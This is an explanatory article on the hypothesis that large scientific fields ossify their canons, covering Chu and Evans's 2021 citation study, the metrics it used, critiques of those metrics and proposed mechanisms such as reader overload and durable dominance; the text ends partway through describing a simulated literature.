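# Slowed canonical progress in large scientific fields, and whether AI safety faces it

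## How citations are used to measure attention and new ideas

Slowed canonical progress is the hypothesis that as a scientific field publishes more papers, it becomes less able to replace its best-known work. The phrase comes from *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which examined 90 million papers and found that in very large fields, citations go to papers that are already famous and the list of famous papers hardly changes. The hypothesis is relevant to any fast-growing literature, including research on AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm.

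The finding runs against the common expectation that more papers should bring faster progress because each adds something, however little. Chu and Evans illustrate this view with a sandpile, where most grains have no visible effect but more grains raise the chance of an avalanche that rearranges the pile. More papers should also make it more likely that at least one contains an important new idea. Universities and governments act on similar reasoning when they judge scholars by how much they publish and compare countries by their totals of papers, patents and scientists.

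Researchers cannot directly observe progress across millions of papers, so they rely mostly on citations, which measure attention. Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis is about whether changes in attention accompany changes in how fast knowledge grows.

### Citations and fields

A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier work. Authors use citations to acknowledge the sources of their methods, ideas and findings, and evaluators often treat citation counts as a rough measure of a paper's importance, as Nature's *The top 100 papers* explains. Systematic counting began in the 1960s, when Eugene Garfield published the Science Citation Index. Much of the research now uses Web of Science, a Clarivate database of 98 million papers going back to 1900.

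Web of Science sorts papers into 241 "subjects", such as oncology, applied physics, or electrical and electronic engineering. Chu and Evans treat each subject as a field because the subjects correspond closely to how journals and university departments classify themselves. Field size is the number of papers published in a field in one year, regardless of how many it published in earlier years or how many scientists work in it.

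These boundaries affect the results. Chu and Evans count only the citations that a paper receives from new papers in its own subject, so a work whose influence is mostly in other subjects will look less important than it is. A subject can also combine communities that have little to do with one another. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), an editorial on the study, raised the concern that averaging over applied physics, which includes lasers, transistors and superconductors, might produce spurious correlations. However, its author could not see how passing fashions in those areas would look like a canon growing steadily more rigid.

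### Canon, turnover and preferential attachment

The canon of a field is the small set of papers that researchers in the field cite most. The cutoff is a choice, and Chu and Evans use the fifty most-cited papers for some purposes and the top 0.1% for others. Turnover is the rate at which papers enter the canon, leave it and change rank within it. A canon is ossified when it hardly changes from year to year.

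Some turnover is noise, because small fluctuations in citation counts can reorder a list. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, regard sustained turnover as a possible sign of health, because better ideas should displace older ones in a healthy community. A lack of turnover is harder to interpret, since a canon may stay the same because nobody notices the better papers or because nobody has written any.

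Preferential attachment is one process that shapes a canon. Papers gain new citations in proportion to those they already have, so a paper with thirty citations is three times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with ten. The idea has roots in Robert Merton's sociological paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which described how eminent scientists receive disproportionate credit for work that others have matched. Merton named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the principle into a mathematical model and applied it to papers.

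Price's simplest version uses an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random. If it is red, it counts as a success, comparable to a citation, and the player returns it with an extra red ball. A black ball ends the game. The chance of a further success after *n* successes is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which starts at one half and rises to two thirds, then three quarters. If the player plays 1,000 such urns, about 500 will end with no successes and about ten will reach 99 or more.

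Because all the urns were identical at the start, luck and accumulation alone can produce great inequality in citations, even among papers of equal quality. A skewed distribution is therefore weak evidence that the top papers are much better than the rest. Preferential attachment can also help a new paper rise, so it doesn't have to freeze a canon. A few early citations bring readers, some of whom cite the paper in turn, and over some years it may enter the canon.

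### Measuring inequality and stability

To study these patterns across many fields, researchers need to reduce a year of citations to a few numbers. The simplest is citation share, the fraction of a field's citations in a year that goes to a given group of papers. The table below shows an invented field with five papers and twenty citations, along with two possible rankings a year later.

| Paper | Citations this year | Rank this year | Rank next year, settled field | Rank next year, unsettled field |
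|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Paper A has a citation share of 50%, but that figure doesn't show how the other four papers divide the remainder. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists also apply to incomes, takes all five papers into account. One way to calculate it is to take every pair of papers, add up the differences between their citation counts, and divide by the number of papers times the total number of citations. The differences for the ten pairs in the table add up to 50. Five papers times 20 total citations is 100, so the Gini coefficient is 50/100, or 0.5.

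If each paper had received four citations, every difference would be zero and so would the coefficient. If one paper had received all twenty, the differences would add up to 80 and the coefficient would be 0.8. This maximum possible coefficient is below 1 only because the field is so small; with thousands of papers, it is very close to 1.

The Gini coefficient does not depend on which papers are on top, so measuring the stability of the ranking requires a different statistic. Suppose that next year the five papers again receive ten, six, three, one and no citations, but distributed as shown in the last column. The coefficient is still 0.5, although C has fallen from third place to last and D has risen from fourth to second.

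Chu and Evans use Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely the order of one year's most-cited list matches the order of the next. For each paper one takes the difference between its two ranks and squares it. With *S* for the sum of the squares and *n* for the number of papers, the correlation is

1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In the settled field, A and B have swapped places, and so have D and E. Each of the four has moved by one rank, so *S* is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. In the unsettled field, *S* is 14 and the correlation is 0.3. The correlation would be 1 if the order were identical and −1 if it were completely reversed.

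A rank correlation is most informative about changes in rank among papers that appear on both lists. Papers that join or leave the list need a separate count. Bao and Teplitskiy, for example, measure citation churn as the number of papers that receive a citation at one step but received none at the step before. A literature can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Churn can be high among obscure papers while the top of the list, which is what matters for ossification, stays unchanged.

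### The disruption index

Citation shares and rank correlations describe the standing of old papers, but they don't measure how a new paper affects attention to earlier work. The disruption index is meant to measure this by checking whether later papers that cite a paper also cite its sources. Funk and Owen-Smith devised the index for inventions in *A dynamic network measure of technological change* (2017), and Wu, Wang and Evans applied it to scientific papers in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017).

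The calculation begins with one focal paper and its reference list. It then sorts later papers into three groups. The letter *i* stands for the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references, *j* for the number that cite the focal paper together with at least one of its references, and *k* for the number that cite at least one of the references but leave out the focal paper. The index is

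D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

Suppose six later papers cite only the focal paper, two cite it along with its references, and twelve cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12) = 4/20 = 0.2. The score would be 1 if every later paper cited the focal paper without its references, meaning it had completely replaced them in later citations, and −1 if every later paper cited both.

Because *k* appears only in the denominator, a larger *k* moves both positive and negative scores closer to zero. If *k* were 92 instead of 12, the same focal paper with the same eight citations would score 0.04. If many papers cite a focal paper's sources without citing the focal paper itself, it will therefore score near zero, almost regardless of whether the papers that do cite it also cite its sources. Most scores are small. In the data that Chu and Evans used, a D of about 0.026 was enough to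 put a paper in the top 5%.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, report a D of 0.96 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix of DNA, which replaced a rival model of the molecule. They report a D of −0.005 for the 2001 draft human genome paper, which organised and extended a body of data that later authors continued to cite.

Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, by Bak and co-authors, introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift on their own into a state where a small disturbance can set off a very large one. Most later papers that cite it do not cite its references. The other reported turning a gas of sodium atoms into a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted long before. Papers that cite it almost always cite its predecessors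 too, so it counts as developing earlier work and gets a low score. The experiment also won Wolfgang Ketterle a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a paper with a low score can still be very important.

The index has become a standard tool, but researchers still dispute its validity, as Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) point out in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*. Huang and Xie (2026) show in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the index falls mechanically as reference lists grow longer.

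### What citations leave out

All these measures count every citation the same way, but authors cite for many reasons. Bao and Teplitskiy distinguish substantive citations, which acknowledge work that influenced the author, from rhetorical ones, which help persuade readers and reviewers whether or not the cited work had any influence. An author can cite a paper rhetorically without reading it closely, or at all. One study they discuss found that 9.5% of a sample of psychology citations mischaracterised the cited paper.

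Rhetorical citations are common. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede, Menietti and colleagues, 2020) drew on a survey of 9,380 authors about why they had cited particular works, and found that 54% of the citations reflected little or no influence from the cited work. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) surveyed about 200 researchers. About a quarter said they cited some authors to stay on good terms with them, nearly a third said they cited papers from journals in which they hoped to publish, and 11% said they copied references from other papers' lists.

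A citation to a canonical paper is more likely than average to reflect real use. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues found that low-influence citations go disproportionately to lightly cited papers, while authors discover highly cited papers earlier in their projects and read them more closely. Part of this is an effect of fame itself, because respondents rated a paper's quality lower when the survey revealed that it had few citations. A canonical paper's existing reputation may therefore have contributed to its use.

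Citations can also understate influence. An idea can become so familiar that authors stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." Li and colleagues give the example of John Nash's original work on equilibrium in game theory, which drew fewer citations once the concept became common knowledge. Citation counts alone therefore can't show whether a paper left the canon because it failed or because its ideas were fully absorbed.

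Another difficulty is that the most-cited papers mostly describe laboratory techniques. The top paper in Web of Science, published in 1951, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution and has more than 350,000 citations, as Nature reported in April 2025. A 2001 paper on analysing gene expression is fifth, with nearly 150,000 citations according to UF College of Pharmacy's *UF pharmacy professor’s paper ranks No. 2 in citations this century* (2025). The papers that announced the accelerating expansion of the universe, a discovery that won a Nobel Prize, were far from the top 100 when Nature published its list in 2014.

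A field's canon can therefore ossify while its ideas keep changing. A laboratory may use the same protein test for forty years even as its theories change completely. Chu and Evans concede that few people would call molecular biology stagnant, although its most-cited paper every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper describing another protein test.

Method papers probably do not account for everything. Physics Today rejected that explanation for physics because the most-cited articles in the journal *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods. One of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of the 2014 Nobel Prize for the blue light-emitting diode. A single journal is weak evidence, though, and the explanation is strongest in the life sciences, where papers on protein tests and similar techniques receive so many of the citations.

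## The 2021 study of 241 subjects

Chu and Evans derived six predictions from a theory that, in crowded fields, overloaded readers fall back on papers they already know and new ideas that arrive too quickly crowd one another out. They tested the predictions on the papers that Web of Science lists for 1960 to 2014, a dataset of 90,637,277 papers and 1,821,810,360 citations.

Each observation is one subject in one year, such as oncology in 1985, so Chu and Evans could compare large subjects with small ones and each subject with its own earlier years. Subjects range from hundreds of papers a year to more than 100,000, so they measured size on a logarithmic scale, where growth from 1,000 papers to 10,000 counts the same as growth from 10,000 to 100,000.

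Under the six predictions, the most-cited papers in a larger field (its canon) should receive a bigger share of new citations, and the list of those papers should change less from year to year. New papers should be less likely ever to reach the canon, and those that do should not get there gradually. A smaller proportion of papers should have positive scores on the disruption index, and a smaller proportion should have very high ones.

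All six predictions held. Physics Today considered it a strength that one hypothesis had produced six testable predictions. But the six tests are not independent, because the first four use the same yearly citation counts. Anything that distorts those counts as a field grows could affect all four.

### Citation shares and the stability of the canon

The most detailed figures on citation shares cover electrical and electronic engineering at three points in the field's growth.

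| Papers published per year | Share of the top 0.1% | Share of the top 1% | Share of the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | slightly above 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | slightly above 20% |

The share of the top 0.1% nearly quadrupled. Across all subjects, the Gini coefficient reaches about 0.5 in the largest fields, a level that Chu and Evans compare to income inequality in the most unequal countries.

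The 43.7% in the last column is surprisingly high, because the least-cited half of a literature usually gets very few citations. Chu and Evans apparently left out papers that nobody cited that year, and most of the papers that remained must have received exactly one citation. Inequality can't be large when nearly every paper on the list has one citation, but it can rise as citations become more plentiful, even if researchers' preferences stay the same.

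Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, showed how sensitive these measures are to volume. When they simulated literatures with fixed underlying inequality but growing numbers of papers and citations, the Gini coefficient fell. Their simulations included uncited papers, which become rarer as citations increase. Excluding such papers removes this downward effect on the coefficient, so growth in volume may explain part of the rise in electrical engineering.

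As a field grows, the ranking of its fifty most-cited papers changes less from year to year. Chu and Evans estimate that the correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" also estimates how much a paper's annual citations change from one year to the next, using a separate regression for each group of papers with similar citation rank and field size. In small fields, annual citations to the most-cited papers decline at about the same rate as those to less-cited papers. In fields of about 100,000 papers a year, annual citations to the most-cited papers don't decline on average, while those to papers just outside the top 1% fall by about 17% a year and those to papers at the fifth percentile and below fall by close to a quarter.

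These differences compound. After five years at those rates, a paper at the very top would still receive as many citations per year as it did at first. One just outside the top 1% would receive about 39% as many as it did at first, and one further down about 24%.

### The prospects of new papers

A new paper is less likely to ever reach the top 0.1% of its field, even for a single year, when more papers are published alongside it. Chu and Evans found this both across fields in the same year and within individual fields over time. *Science is getting harder* points out that papers in smaller fields had a better than 0.1% chance of spending some time in the top 0.1%, which implies that the papers in that group changed over time. In the largest fields, the chance fell below 0.1%.

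Papers that succeed in large fields do so quickly. Chu and Evans used papers from 1980 to estimate how long a successful paper took to reach the top 0.1%. The median was nine years in a field of 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field of 100,000. Preferential attachment has time to work over nine years, but it can't contribute much to a rise within one year, because few papers that cite the new paper exist yet.

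Chu and Evans used disruption index scores that Wu and colleagues had already calculated. The predicted share of papers with a score above zero is 49% when a field publishes 1,000 papers in a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The predicted share in the top 5% of the whole dataset drops from 8.8% to 3.6% to 0.6%. These are the steepest declines in the study, but critics attribute much of the fall in such scores to changes in how authors cite.

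### Separating field size from time

Most fields grew between 1960 and 2014, so a pattern that looks like an effect of size could be an effect of age. A young field may explore many directions until its researchers settle on a productive set of ideas, whose success then attracts more researchers. In that case the stable canon would help cause the growth rather than result from it. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, admit that they can't rule this out directly, but they doubt that any early canon could remain the best basis for a field's work for many decades.

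The study tried to separate the effects of field size and the passage of time with a regression on the year-to-year rank correlation. The regression includes subject effects, which give each subject its own baseline so that only changes within a subject count, and year effects, which remove anything that shifted all subjects at once. A tenfold increase in field size is associated with a rise of 0.09 in the rank correlation. When a steady trend over time replaced the year effects, the estimate was almost the same, and each year added 0.006. Growing tenfold was therefore associated with about the same rise as ageing by fifteen years.

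Within subjects, the estimated increase in rank correlation is 0.09 for each tenfold increase in papers per year, little more than a third of what the headline figures imply. Those figures rise from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000, or about 0.245 per tenfold increase. At the within-subject rate, a field with a correlation of 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year would reach about 0.43 at 100,000.

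Differences between fields account for part of the gap. The headline figures compare all subject-years, so they partly compare large subjects such as biochemistry with small ones that work very differently. Biochemists might cite the same few laboratory techniques even if their field were small. If so, including biochemistry makes the effect of size look larger than it is. Subject effects remove these differences between subjects.

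Time accounts for more of the increase in rank correlation than field size does. At 0.006 a year, 54 years add about 0.32, while a hundredfold increase in size adds 0.18. Large fields appear mostly in later years, so a simple comparison of small and large fields overstates the effect of size by including changes that would have happened over time anyway.

The smaller estimate, 0.09, could be too low. If large fields have stable canons because they are large, the subject effects discard some of the evidence for that. Science as a whole also grew throughout the period, and the year effects absorb any consequence of that shared growth. But a comparison without these controls can't separate the effect of size from everything else that differs between fields and decades, so 0.09 is the better estimate of the effect of a field's own growth.

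Chu and Evans have some further evidence that field size matters independently of time. In biochemistry and molecular biology, the correlation between the year and the logarithm of field size was only 0.32, yet citation patterns still varied with size as they did in other fields. Physics Today added that China's recent rise in scientific output could hardly explain correlations already noticeable in the 1970s.

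The supplement includes a regression with subject and year effects for the rank correlation, but not for citation inequality or the chance of entering the canon. The raw slopes for those two measures may shrink just as much once the effects are added. Chu and Evans (2021) have posted the measures for every subject-year, so other researchers could run the missing regressions.

### Whether authors change how they cite

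A field's citations could shift towards the canon even if no researcher changed their habits. Researchers who trained when the field was small might keep reading widely, while newcomers who trained in a crowded field cite the famous papers. To test this, Chu and Evans compared citations by the same author at different times in electrical and electronic engineering.

When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. The probability of citing a paper in the top 1% also rose by about two points, and the probability for the bottom half fell by about the same amount. For the top 0.1%, the increase is large, equal to about half of the 4.2-point rise in its total share of citations as the field grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year.

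The size of the field when an author first published made little difference. In regressions that included both this and the field's current size, the estimated effect of current size was 16 to 30 times larger. Veterans and newcomers both cited the canon more as the field grew, which counts against the idea that a new generation with different training caused the shift.

The evidence for a size effect is weaker here than in the regression across subjects, because electrical engineering has only one size in any given year. The regression controls for time with a straight line, so it can separate size from time only where the field's growth departed from a steady trend. If search engines that rank papers by citations spread during a burst of growth, for example, their influence would look like an effect of size.

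### Chance and the order of the top fifty

Rankings also become steadier in large fields for a purely arithmetical reason. If citations arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the number a paper receives in a year follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. A count expected to be 10 will typically be off by about 3, or roughly 30%, while one expected to be 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, or 3%.

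If two papers have expected counts of 10 and 12 citations a year, the weaker paper will finish ahead about one year in three, counting ties as half. Their order will therefore differ between two successive annual lists nearly half the time, even though neither paper's importance has changed. For the same ratio at higher counts, the weaker paper's chance of finishing ahead in a given year is smaller. It is about one in eleven at 100 and 120 citations, and about one in 100,000 at 1,000 and 1,200.

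Papers at the top of a large field receive more citations, which makes random error smaller relative to their counts, so a list of the top fifty will hold steadier even if readers are as open to new work as before. The shares for electrical engineering give a rough estimate of this effect. If papers in the least-cited half received one citation each, the average paper in the top 0.1% received about 17 citations a year from within the field when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 140 when it published 100,000. The typical random error falls from about a quarter of the count to about a twelfth.

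The closest published version of this argument was not a response to Chu and Evans. Varga (2022), in *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers*, modelled a group of papers that gain new citations by preferential attachment, with Poisson variation around the expected number. In this model, the proportion of the differences in new citations that past citations account for is

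R² = V / (V + m),

where *m* is the average number of new citations per paper and *V* is the variance across papers in the expected number. The *m* in the denominator represents luck, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean.

Varga used the formula to show that rankings become more predictable when citations are more unequal. If the total number of citations stays fixed while the gaps between papers widen, *V* rises and *m* does not, so chance is less likely to reverse the order. In Web of Science data from 1970 onwards, he found that inequality among papers with at least two citations had generally increased and that papers' early ranks had become better predictors of their later ranks.

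The same formula also applies to growth. Suppose papers have an average of 4 expected new citations and *V* is also 4, so R² is 0.5. If every paper's expected citations increase tenfold, the average rises to 40 and *V* rises to 400, because variance grows with the square. R² is then 400/440, or about 0.91. The ranking is now far more predictable, although each paper's share of attention has not changed.

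Chu and Evans cite a study by Blumm and colleagues on how chance can disturb rankings. Caldarelli (2012) summarised it for physicists in *The Longevity of Rankings*. The study examined six ranking systems, from word use to company values, and found that an item keeps its rank only if its score fluctuates by less than the gap between it and its neighbours. Citations to papers in the *Physical Review* journals did not meet this condition. Each paper's count stayed near a stable average but still fluctuated enough for papers with similar counts to change places.

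The regression behind the 0.09 estimate doesn't correct for this. Subject and year effects remove fixed differences between fields and changes common to all of them, but the citation counts of a field's top papers tend to rise as the field grows, and the regression doesn't control for those counts. Part of the 0.09 may therefore be a reduction in noise. By the same reasoning, some of the turnover in small fields was noise rather than better ideas replacing worse ones, and losing it does no harm.

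Chance also affects the results on fading and on entry to the canon. Suppose a paper averages 10 citations a year and happens to receive 15 in one year. That may put it among a small field's most-cited papers, and a return to 10 the next year will look like a loss of a third. For a paper that averages 1,000 citations a year, an equally unusual year would mean about 1,050, and the apparent loss afterward would be only 5%. Lucky years also help explain why a higher proportion of papers in small fields reach the top 0.1% at some point.

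Poisson variation probably doesn't explain everything. Real citations also fluctuate with fashions and new discoveries, which can move a paper with 1,000 citations as easily as one with 10. Chance reordering also doesn't explain why the same engineers came to cite the canon more, although a larger volume of citations might contribute to that. A direct test would discard citations at random from a large field until its top papers had no more than those of a small field, and then recalculate the rank correlation. Kim and colleagues devised a similar resampling correction for measures of inequality, but Chu and Evans did not report one for the stability of rankings.

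### Whether a fixed canon means slow progress

Growth could make canons more stable without slowing progress, as the example of molecular biology suggests. In reply, Chu and Evans cite economic research showing that similar scientific gains now take much more money and effort. They ask whether researchers might be missing productive new ideas because they are locked into overworked areas.

Falling research productivity fits that explanation, but it also fits others. *Science is getting harder* cites Chu and Evans' results as evidence that discoveries have become smaller. On this view, new papers fail to displace old ones because readers correctly judge that few deserve to. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using citation data, but changing how researchers read and publish would help only if good work is going unnoticed.

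Some of the evidence in the essay doesn't depend on citations. The information scientist Staša Milojević counted the distinct topics in paper titles, sampling the same number of phrases from each year. The number of topics generally rose during the twentieth century, then levelled off and began to decline slightly. This is consistent with science expanding more slowly, but the counts cover science as a whole, so they can't show whether large fields slowed more than small ones.

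The objection that the most-cited papers are mostly methods papers is harder to answer. According to *Physics Today*, as the number of scientists grows, so does the number who need to cite a standard technique. A paper describing a useful protein test could therefore gain citation share and hold its rank simply because the field is growing. The magazine's counterexamples from *Applied Physics Letters* don't show that canonical papers of other kinds have become harder to displace.

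The immunologist Peter Bretscher proposed a more direct check in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* (Bretscher, 2022). He pointed out that Chu and Evans did not measure different types of paper separately, and suggested comparing papers that report new methods with papers that challenge accepted ideas. If only the methods papers had become entrenched, the finding would be about laboratory tools. The evidence that a field's growth hinders new thinking would be much stronger if papers with challenging ideas also had more difficulty in larger fields.

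The ten largest subjects in the data include mathematics and two branches of computer science, where laboratory protocols can't explain a stable canon. Chu and Evans report that the main pattern also holds within individual large fields. Mathematics and computer science have standard techniques of their own, however, so these results narrow the objection but don't eliminate it.

Bretscher finds the broader hypothesis plausible because of his experience in immunology, one of the fastest-growing biological sciences. He describes findings that conflict with the leading theories of how the immune system decides whether to respond, and says that researchers have neglected them for decades. One example is evidence that the dose of a foreign substance influences which type of immune response follows. His account illustrates how ossification might look from inside a field, but he also proposed a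 rival theory that these findings support.

Progress may also happen in communities smaller than the 241 subjects. A field of 100,000 papers a year might consist of 100 communities, each publishing 1,000. Every community could regularly replace its leading papers while the field's fifty most-cited papers stayed the same because all the communities use them. Adding the communities' citations together would also reduce the random variation in those papers' counts, so the field would look more rigid than any of its communities.

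Chu and Evans respond that fields are real social units. Established scholars pass on their view of a field through reading lists and course sequences, and departments enforce its boundaries when they hire and promote. This is a good reason to care about a field's canon, but it doesn't show that progress depends on changing it. Chu and Evans acknowledge that studying smaller communities at this scale would require better ways of classifying papers, perhaps by detecting clusters in changing citation networks.

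### Why publishing less is impractical, and what might help

Even if too many papers cause the problem, Chu and Evans think publishing fewer may be impossible. Governments and universities are unlikely to accept limits on annual publications, close journals and research institutes, or reduce the number of scientists. A scientist who published less because they agreed with the study would damage their own career and the prospects of their colleagues and students. If other incentives stayed the same, a limit on output could even make things worse, because researchers might use the few papers they were allowed for safe work close to the canon.

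The study's regression gives another reason for doubt. If a tenfold change in field size shifts the rank correlation by 0.09, halving a field's output would lower it by only about 0.03, assuming the effect of growth is fully reversible. The canon would remain almost as stable as before.

The remedies they propose would instead change where attention goes:

- A clearer hierarchy of journals, in which the most prestigious ones reserve space for work that is less rooted in the canon.
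- Hiring and promotion, especially at leading institutions, that rewards fewer, deeper and more original papers.
- A widely used measure of how far a paper departs from the canon, to help people evaluate papers, grant applications and scholars.
- Graduate training that makes future researchers more comfortable with unfamiliar ideas.

Chu and Evans base their proposal for journals on the view that attention is the scarce resource. Online access has made it easier to find individual articles regardless of the journal, and they think this has weakened one of the ways a whole field could focus on the same new idea. Their proposal would give more power to the editors of top journals, and it would work only if those editors were better than ordinary readers at recognising important departures from the canon.

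Physics Today also favoured a better measure of novelty, and objected that publication limits would restrict free expression. But authors could easily manipulate a measure based on references, because they could appear more original by citing fewer famous papers.

Chu was less hopeful about reform from within. In a January 2022 talk, *Too many papers?* (Chu, 2022), he said that de-emphasising quantity was impossible and that large fields were very hard to change from inside. He suggested that scientists who wanted to change a field might have to work outside it or leave academia.

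Bretscher proposed that research funders set up a second panel alongside the usual panel of specialists. It would be made up mostly of successful researchers from neighbouring fields, and applicants would choose which panel assessed them. He expects non-specialists to be more open to proposals that challenge accepted ideas, partly because they have less invested in them. By Bretscher's account, Chu agreed in *Reply to Bretscher* (2022) that the plan might bring more money to work outside the canon but doubted that it would be enough, because ossification also affects publishing, promotion and invitations to meetings. A funder could, however, test the plan by comparing the later citation patterns of papers that each panel had supported.

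## Why more papers might protect old ones, and a simulated literature

Citation counts can show that larger fields have steadier canons, but not what readers and authors did to cause this. Chu and Evans tested predictions of two proposed mechanisms, overloaded readers and new ideas crowding one another out, but did not observe either mechanism.

### Overloaded readers

Readers and reviewers who can't weigh every new paper on its merits need an easy shortcut, such as asking which well-known paper each one resembles. A paper that resembles nothing familiar takes longer to understand, so reviewers are less likely to accept it and readers are less likely to cite it. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of famous papers, which Chu and Evans, borrowing from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, call "intellectual badges". Some authors avoid ideas that would be hard to present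 this way. Each new paper then adds citations to the canon, which makes canonical papers even more useful as badges.

A reader with time for 120 papers can read 60% of the relevant ones if there are 200, so an unknown paper only has to look better than 80 others to be read. If there are 800, she can read 15% of them, and an unknown paper has to look better than 680 others.

A simulation by Bao and Teplitskiy provides numbers for this example. The simulated papers have a quality between 0 and 1, with most near the bottom, and each citation adds 0.001 to a paper's apparent quality. If no paper had any citations, the cutoff for the best 120 would be a quality of about 0.08 among 200 papers and 0.27 among 800. An uncited paper of quality 0.25 would make the reader's list in the small literature but not in the large one. A paper of quality 0.20 with 100 citations would have an apparent quality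 of 0.30 and make both lists. Although relying on citations was a reasonable way to save time, in the larger literature it would lead her to read the worse paper instead of the better one.

Bao and Teplitskiy cite research that found the order of economics working papers in a list influenced which ones people read and cited. This supports the idea that readers use shortcuts, but not the claim that they rely on shortcuts more as a field grows.

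### Crowded ideas and the sandpile

The argument about crowding uses the sandpile again, this time as physicists model it. Grains fall onto a simulated pile, and when a spot becomes too steep, it topples and passes sand to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. If each grain falls only after all movement has stopped, the pile eventually reaches a state in which a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile. Chu and Evans compare this to an idea spreading from its author's close colleagues to an entire field. They argue that when grains fall quickly, small avalanches interfere with one another and none can cross the pile. By analogy, a field with too many new papers would have many papers with small followings and no new canonical work.

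For the effect of fast dropping, Chu and Evans cite a paper that Chu had co-written as a physicist. Adami and Chu, in *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes*, studied chains of events in which each event directly causes *m* others on average. They found that

m = 1 / (1 + R_c/R_p),

where R_c is the rate at which new competitors arrive and R_p is the rate at which existing groups grow. When competitors hardly ever arrive, *m* is close to 1 and very large chains can occur. As they arrive faster, *m* falls and large chains become extremely rare. The average chain, including the event that started it, has 1/(1 − *m*) members. If new competitors arrive at a hundredth of the rate at which existing groups grow, that is 101 members. At a tenth it is 11, and when the two rates are equal it is 2.

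Adami and Chu tested the formula on digital organisms and on fossils of marine animals, not on papers. If it is applied to papers, field size does not matter in itself, because *m* depends on a ratio. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 start a new line of work and 900 extend an existing one, each line gets nine follow-ups on average. If the field grows to 100,000 papers in the same proportions, the average is still nine. Overload would even increase the average, because authors who avoid unfamiliar ideas start fewer new lines.

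The crowding argument works better as a claim about how much of the field a paper reaches. Nine follow-ups are 0.9% of a year's papers in the small field but only 0.009% in the large one, so the same number of follow-ups is much less likely to attract the whole field's attention. The canon could then stay fixed while smaller communities within the field make steady progress.

The sandpile analogy is less reliable. In *Avalanche Merging and Continuous Flow in a Sandpile Model*, Corral and Paczuski simulated a one-dimensional pile and gradually increased the rate at which grains fell at one end. The avalanches that carried sand off the pile became larger, and above a critical rate they merged into a continuous flow. No single grain caused that flow, which fits part of Chu and Evans' account. But a pile in constant motion doesn't resemble a canon that hardly changes. The flow was confined to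 a thin layer at the surface, which may be the closest parallel, since new papers might similarly come and go without changing the canon.

### Durable dominance

Chu had developed the broader theory in research on business. In his doctoral dissertation, *Durable Dominance*, Chu (2014) asked why some leaders keep their position when competition increases. For example, between 1976 and 2009 the number of US mutual funds grew from 385 to 11,452, yet Fidelity's market share rose from 6% to about 12% and Vanguard's from 3.6% to about 12%.

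He argues that this happens because newcomers do the most harm to the firms just below the top. If a market has one leader and ten strong challengers, customers can compare all eleven, and a good or lucky challenger may overtake the leader. If ninety more challengers enter, few customers will compare all 101 firms. The leader is still easy to recognise, but each challenger must spend more effort competing with others its own size.

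A leader can also become harder to overtake when growth stops being proportional to size. Chu imagined a rule under which everyone, including Bill Gates, could gain or lose only $1,000 a day. A poor student who gained that amount every day for fifty years would have less than $20 million, while Gates, then worth about $70 billion, would stay far ahead even if he lost it every day. Weaker preferential attachment could protect the canon in the same way, because a new paper needs its early citations to attract more if it is to catch up.

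The evidence from mutual funds fits the theory. Chu used data on 5,532 funds from 1980 to 2010 and treated funds as competitors when they held similar stocks. The entry of a similar fund reduced the flow of money into 96.5% of existing funds, but the top 1.3% gained almost $70 million on average. *A Theory of Durable Dominance* (Chu, 2018) added simulations in which leading firms kept their lead much longer when new competition made other firms' sizes change more slowly.

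Chu expected the theory to apply to ideas as well as firms. In one way it should apply more strongly to papers, because a new paper usually cites famous ones, while a new mutual fund doesn't give money to Fidelity. The theory also assumes that newcomers rarely enter at the top, which the fast-rising papers in the largest fields contradict.

### What happened in the simulated literature

Bao and Teplitskiy built their simulation to study rhetorical citations, but it also let them change only the size of a literature. In each run, 1,000 authors publish one after another. The standard literature has 600 papers, of which each author can read 120 and cite 40.

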